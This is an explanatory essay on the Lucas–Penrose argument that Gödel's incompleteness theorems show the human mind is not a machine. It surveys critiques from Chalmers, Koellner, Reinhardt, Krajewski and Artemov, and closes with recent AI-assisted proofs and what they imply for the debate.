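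The last line contradicts assumption 4.

The derivation doesn't require the reasoner's beliefs to be computable. In the proof of Gödel's second theorem, computability matters because it lets PA express "F proves A" and verify that provability in F obeys principles like 1 to 3. Here B is a new word added to the language of arithmetic, so PA can construct G whatever B means, and we assume the principles instead of proving them.

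In a recent blog post, *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz reaches a similar result with a different argument. If someone's mathematical beliefs are computably enumerable (a computer could list them), a standard proof supplies the principle that corresponds to 3. If they are not, it is enough that whenever the person believes A, they also believe that they believe A. Schwarz concludes that even a non-mechanical mind that is aware of its own beliefs cannot consistently believe that they are consistent. A reader pointed out that someone might believe in ordinary words that their beliefs are consistent without believing the formal sentence that expresses this, and Schwarz acknowledged the gap. Putnam had accused Lucas of confusing two such statements.

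McCullough's derivation undermines Penrose's second argument because a non-computable mind would reach the same contradiction. The contradiction therefore gives us no reason to reject the supposition that I am F. Chalmers thought we should give up assumption 4 instead, and that perhaps we are sound but cannot know it with complete certainty. He allowed that one could reject another of the assumptions, but argued that this would not save Penrose's argument, which implicitly relied on all four.

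### Penrose's restriction to Π1 sentences

Penrose found it hard to believe that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods, since the whole point of a proof is to produce belief. He thought the contradiction came from letting the reasoner have beliefs about every kind of sentence. Mathematicians had learned a similar lesson from set theory, where one can reason about sets of sets, but the set of all sets leads to contradictions.

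His remedy was to count only Π1 sentences as beliefs. He imagined a reasoner that asserts a Π1 sentence if and only if it is true. No computer could do this, but the description is consistent. The reasoner may privately reflect that all its assertions are true, as long as it asserts only Π1 sentences. McCullough's sentence G states that G is not among the true Π1 sentences. G causes no trouble because it is not a Π1 sentence, so it is true and the reasoner never asserts it.

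The example shows that a reasoner with restricted beliefs can trust itself without contradiction. It does not show that people are like this reasoner, whose assertions are true by definition. The second argument must also work under the same restriction, but Stern found in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that two of the argument's steps fail even if we allow all the sentences of arithmetic.

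"I am F" is not a sentence of arithmetic, because it is about what people can prove. If we know only that the Π1 sentences proved by F are true, F might also prove "if I am F, then 0 = 1", which is false if I am F. Adding "I am F" as an axiom would then make F′ inconsistent, so step 3 fails. Step 6 has a similar problem. If F matches my reasoning only about Π1 sentences, it need not prove "if I am F, then G(F′)", which is not a Π1 sentence either. Penrose's imaginary reasoner could keep such thoughts private, but the argument as he summarised it in 1996 needs F to prove them.

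### Can a better theory of truth save the argument?

Without the restriction, the argument needs two principles about what an idealised human mind can prove. The first is that everything such a mind can prove is true. The second is that whenever we have proved something, we may conclude that such a mind can prove it. Results by John Myhill and Richard Montague in the 1960s show that these principles are inconsistent together, though each sounds harmless. Let D be the sentence "an idealised mind cannot prove D". If such a mind could prove D, then D would be true, and so the mind could not prove it. Hence an idealised mind cannot prove D. But that is just the sentence D, so we have proved D, and by the second principle an idealised mind can prove it, which is a contradiction. Stern credits Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro, among others, with noticing that Penrose's premises are inconsistent. From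 inconsistent premises one can derive anything, including "I am not F".

A natural response is to look for a theory of truth and provability that avoids such paradoxes, then formulate the argument in it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the theory would have to be "type-free", meaning that its words for truth and provability apply even to sentences containing those words. He constructed such a theory, DTK, from an earlier theory of truth by Feferman.

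Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that DTK distinguishes determinate sentences, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as "this sentence is not true". We may infer "A is true" or "people can know A" from A only if A is determinate. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate, but "I am F" is indeterminate if it covers every sentence in the language of DTK. Two of Penrose's steps make these inferences from indeterminate sentences, so Koellner judged the argument invalid in DTK. He also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute mechanism, and gave reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not settle the question either.

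Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, tried to repair both steps by taking "I am F" to mean only that F matches human knowledge of arithmetic. They concluded that if such an F exists, people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that F cannot derive. Because that truth is outside arithmetic, their result leaves open whether a machine could produce all the arithmetic that people can know, which Penrose wanted to rule out.

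Gödel thought that a solution to these paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Stern's *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* (2018) showed that KF, an existing theory of truth, yields such an argument. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Any machine that follows classical logic proves "L or not L". If people can prove exactly what the machine proves, and everything they can prove is true, then "L or not L" is true. KF then implies that either L or "not L" is true, and each leads to a contradiction. So no such machine can match the human mind.

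Stern acknowledged that this depends on an odd feature of KF, which proves some sentences and also proves that they are not true. In KF one cannot even show that the conclusion, "the mind is not a machine", is true. The argument doesn't use a Gödel sentence or depend on whether the machine is computable. Every machine it considers proves "L or not L", but according to KF people cannot prove that sentence. The mind therefore differs from these machines by failing to prove something they all prove.

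## If the argument fails, does it follow that the mind is a machine?

The failure of the Lucas–Penrose argument does not show that the mind is a machine. The critics who agreed that the argument fails held very different views of the mind.

Davis was a mechanist. De Mol and colleagues report that he said so in a 2008 interview and a 2016 essay, and that he was convinced human brains cannot get past incompleteness. But he did not think anyone had proved this. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), he wrote that there is every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms, but that nobody knows whether they do anything else. He thought that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours the view that they don't.

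In that paper, Davis attacked the idea of "hypercomputation", the claim that some physical device could compute what no Turing machine can. He objected that such proposals drop the finiteness conditions on which Turing's analysis depends. But when he asked whether we could rule out a future discovery of this kind, he answered "Of course not". Penrose's new physics of the brain would be such a discovery, so Davis left that possibility open, while denying that Gödel's theorem gives us any reason to expect it.

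Davis's belief that the mind is a machine fits his view of mathematical knowledge. Davis (2018) argued in *Pragmatic platonism*, a later printing of his 2012 essay, that all mathematical knowledge is empirical to a greater or lesser extent. If he is right, mathematicians have no infallible insight that a machine would lack. But it doesn't follow that a machine could weigh the evidence as they do.

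Feferman, by contrast, was convinced of the "extreme implausibility" of a computational model of the mind, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. His own reasons came from how mathematicians work. A machine could in principle look for a proof by generating every proof in a system until one ended with the right sentence, and Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians do anything similar. They use heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and only the finished proof can be checked mechanically. This is a claim about how people find proofs, whereas mechanism, as Koellner defines it, concerns only which theorems they could prove, and very different methods can produce the same theorems.

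Putnam helped to found functionalism, which in its early form compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, but he later abandoned it. By 1995 he held that the norms of ideal mathematics need not reduce to a program. He was just as firm in rejecting the Lucas–Penrose argument, which he called "a straightforward case of a mathematical fallacy" in his review of *Shadows of the Mind*.

Chalmers was closer to Davis, but he separated three questions that Penrose had conflated, namely what it takes to simulate human behaviour, to produce consciousness, and to explain consciousness. Chalmers thought that the right computation would be enough to simulate our behaviour and produce consciousness, but that neither computation nor physics alone could explain consciousness. As Chalmers read him, Penrose held that all three require physics that goes beyond computation. A successful Gödelian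 argument would settle only the question about simulation. It would not explain why quantum processes in the brain should be accompanied by experience, which Chalmers found as puzzling as why computation should be.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that no human proof could settle, or possibly both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

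1. Let K be the set of sentences that an idealised human mind can prove, and assume that they are all true.
2. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the sentences in K. They are then the theorems of a formal system F.
3. F proves only truths, so it is consistent. Con(F) is therefore true, and F does not prove it.
4. F proves everything that the idealised mind can prove, so the mind cannot prove Con(F) either. Nor can it prove the negation of Con(F), which is false.
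5. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, at least one arithmetical question is absolutely unsolvable for us.

The later solution of Hilbert's tenth problem lets us state the unsolvable question as Davis did, as an equation that has no integer solutions, although no human could ever prove that it has none.

Lucas claimed to have shown that no machine is equivalent to the mind. To derive this from the disjunction, he would have to show that no such unsolvable question exists, which Gödel's theorem does not help him do. According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either. He also said that a mind equivalent to a machine would be unable to understand its own functioning fully and would mistake this inability for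 boundlessness. That would explain the feeling, on which Penrose relied, that we can always go one step further than any system.

Gödel thought that both possibilities counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot reduce to the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are unsolvable problems, then mathematics is not our own creation, because a creator must know all the properties of what he creates. Neither inference is secure. Against the first, Penrose accepts that the mind surpasses machines but concludes that the brain is not a machine, which is a claim about physics. Against the second, people can create something without knowing all its properties, as the inventors of chess did without knowing whether White can force a win.

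George Boolos raised a more basic difficulty in his 1995 introductory note to the published lecture. Feferman quotes the note with approval. Gödel's theorem shows that a finite machine meeting certain weak conditions cannot print a certain sentence. Gödel concluded that if the human mind is a finite machine, some truths are beyond any proof we can conceive. Boolos saw a gap between the theorem and this conclusion, because it is "certainly not obvious what it means" to say that the mind, or even one person's mind, is a finite machine. If we say only that a Turing machine may *represent* the mind, we leave open how it does so.

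Suppose a program could predict the firing of every neuron in a mathematician's brain. It would predict guesses, jokes, slips and retractions along with the theorems. We could not tell from its predictions which of these count as the mathematician's output, and without a definite output there is no system F whose Gödel sentence we could write down. Feferman thought the objection applied equally to Penrose. It also applies to anyone who asserts mechanism in the sense that Lucas and Penrose deny.

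### Knowing that one is a machine without knowing which

Koellner answers Boolos by stipulating what the question means. He compares only two sets of sentences, those that the idealised mind can prove and those that a machine produces. He says that this is not an adequate analysis of what it would mean to mechanise the mind. The stipulation does allow logicians to prove theorems about the question.

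Most of these theorems are due to the logician William Reinhardt, who worked on them in the 1980s. Koellner states them for a system called EAT, which adds to PA a theory of truth and a symbol K, read as "the idealised mind can prove that". The assumptions about K are generous:

- The mind can prove every truth of elementary logic.
- If it can prove A and can prove that A implies C, it can prove C.
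- Whatever it can prove is true.
- If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.
- It can prove all the axioms of EAT, including the ones in this list.

No actual person comes close to this, because most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the assumptions because they favour his opponents. The more the mind can do, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine.

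The paradox of Myhill and Montague does not arise in EAT. K applies directly to sentences rather than to their code numbers, so nobody can construct the self-referring sentence that the paradox requires.

Reinhardt showed that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. The system does not settle which side is true. Reinhardt distinguished three forms of mechanism, and Koellner reports what happens when we add each of them to EAT. He counts a machine as matching the mind if both yield the same sentences of arithmetic.

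| Form of mechanism | Result of adding it to EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind. | No contradiction (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it. | No contradiction (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove is its match. | Contradiction (Reinhardt) |

The contradiction arises much as Lucas and Penrose imagined. Suppose the mind can prove that machine 5,000 is its match. The mind can also prove that it proves only truths, so it can prove that machine 5,000 produces only truths and is therefore consistent. But then machine 5,000, as the mind's match, must produce the sentence expressing its own consistency, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out.

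If the mind can prove only that *some* machine matches it, the argument cannot start, because the mind has no particular machine whose consistency it could assert. Similarly, the police may know that somebody in a building committed a burglary without knowing who. Reinhardt conjectured that a mind could know it was a machine without knowing which one, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that EAT permits this. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had refuted only the claim that we could know which machine we are.

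Even this refutation covers only what the mind can *prove*, not what someone might discover by studying brains. Nor are the two consistency results evidence that mechanism is true. They mean that nobody can refute it from the assumptions in the list, and Koellner could find no others that Lucas or the early Penrose had relied on. (Penrose's second argument does need more.)

A defender of Lucas who assumes that an idealised mind can tell whether any given system is consistent is already assuming that mechanism is false. Koellner argues this using the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis can be written as a Π1 sentence, R. Because R is Π1, PA with R added as an axiom is consistent if and only if R is true. Anyone who knows whether this system is consistent therefore knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.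 The same holds for every other Π1 sentence, so a mind that could always tell whether a system was consistent could decide every Π1 sentence, which no Turing machine can do.

Koellner ultimately doubts that the debate makes sense in these terms. He compares taking part in it to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and then proceeds rationally. He thinks the idealisation itself is unjustified, beginning with the assumption of a mind that knows every truth of logic. If he is right, the question of whether the mind is a machine in this sense may have no definite answer.

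### The debate since 2018

Most logicians now consider the debate over the argument itself settled. *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), an issue of the Polish journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, collects responses to the Krajewski essay that quotes Gödel's remarks to Wang. Roman Kossak, the issue's editor, writes in the preface that the logic community has rejected Lucas's and Penrose's arguments and that there is little left to add to the logical analysis.

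Krajewski adds a general theorem against Lucas: anyone who applies Lucas's reply systematically will be inconsistent. In a simple version, suppose a fixed procedure answers every consistent machine with a sentence that the machine cannot prove. Because the procedure is fixed, another machine can use all its answers as axioms. If these axioms were consistent, the procedure would have to answer the new machine with a sentence that does not follow from them. But that sentence would itself be one of the axioms, so the answers are inconsistent. Lucas could reply that he follows no fixed procedure when he decides which machines deserve an answer, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

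Krajewski also ranks the claims called mechanism by strength. The strongest is that a human being is a machine, as the French doctor La Mettrie held in the eighteenth century. Narrower versions concern the mind alone, then mathematical thought, then arithmetic. The weakest is only that a machine could reproduce the *results* of our arithmetical thinking, however we reach them. Lucas and Penrose attack this weakest claim because refuting it would refute all the others. When their argument fails, each of the stronger claims still needs its own defence.

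Other contributors pursue Boolos's question. Kossak counts Arnon Avron, Panu Raatikainen and Albert Visser among those who ask what "minds versus machines" means and how to judge an argument that mixes formal mathematics with philosophy. In his title, Avron calls Gödel's disjunction itself problematic. Yong Cheng continues the mathematical analysis, taking up Koellner's work on the disjunction. Jeff Buechner tries to refute arguments of this kind by Lucas, Penrose and, surprisingly, Putnam.

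The argument is still discussed outside logic. Penrose defended it at the Gödel centenary in 2006 and in a 2011 paper. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a conversation recorded in 2024 that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) posted in November 2026, he again explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. Also in 2024, Wesley Wrigley, a logician at the London School of Economics, wrote a magazine article, announced by LSE (2024), arguing that Gödel's theorems do not show this.

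The argument now often appears in discussions of whether computers could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists it among the objections, as the claim that insightful humans can intuit the consistency of many formal systems that cannot prove their own consistency. For the objection to work, people must be able to see the consistency of the one system that matches their own abilities, if there is one, and not just that of many systems. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls the argument contentious and treats the computability of minds as an open question. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) relates Gödel's results to the limits of AI systems but expressly does not aim to show a gap between AI and human reasoning.

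### Can a system verify its own consistency after all?

All the critics so far have accepted that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that in one sense it can, and concludes that the Lucas–Penrose argument fails.

Artemov starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that for each particular number, PA can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He gives a uniform recipe for producing these proofs. Given a derivation in PA, the recipe finds a limit on the complexity of its formulas and defines truth for formulas up to that limit. (PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, but it can for each level of complexity.) The recipe then shows that every line of the derivation is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. PA can prove that the recipe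 always works.

PA still cannot prove Con(PA). Derivations can be arbitrarily complex, and no finite part of PA's axioms can handle all of them, so PA cannot combine the separate proofs for each derivation into a proof of one general sentence. Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency as Hilbert understood it. A machine can verify every derivation it will ever produce, so in his view it lacks nothing that a mind has.

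Lucas and Penrose could reply that they never needed Hilbert's notion. They need a true sentence that F does not prove, and Artemov agrees that Con(F) is one if F is consistent. PA proves that, for each number, it can prove that the number codes no contradiction. Concluding from this that there is no contradiction requires trusting PA's proofs.

Artemov points out that a worthless recipe passes the same formal test. If the given number codes a proof of 0 = 1, the recipe derives the required sentence from that contradiction; otherwise, it checks the number directly. The same recipe works even for PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Someone therefore has to judge informally which recipes are genuine consistency proofs. Artemov answers that logicians already need such judgment to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency. That is fair, but Penrose would say that this judgment takes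 insight. Artemov's result makes the supposed advantage of minds look much smaller, since the machine is missing only one general statement, but the objections that Putnam, Davis and Boolos had already made are still needed.

### Machine mathematics in 2026

Feferman wrote in 1995 that understanding is the aspect of mathematical thought "that machines cannot share with us", and recent AI results bear on this claim. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude had found while trying and failing to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, so we now know that Koellner's example, PA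 with R added, is consistent. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If Feferman meant that machines could not supply ideas of the kind mathematicians get from insight, he was wrong. It is harder to say whether Claude understands the proof. People don't understand it yet either, because it consists of 17 million lines of code, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. None of this tests mechanism in Koellner's sense. Lucas never denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem, since one can always build a machine that has the theorem as an axiom. He denied that any single machine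 could prove exactly what an idealised mind could prove in unlimited time. No finite list of theorems can show that a machine and the idealised mind match in this way, and a machine's failure to prove a theorem would show that they differ only if we also knew that the mind could prove it.
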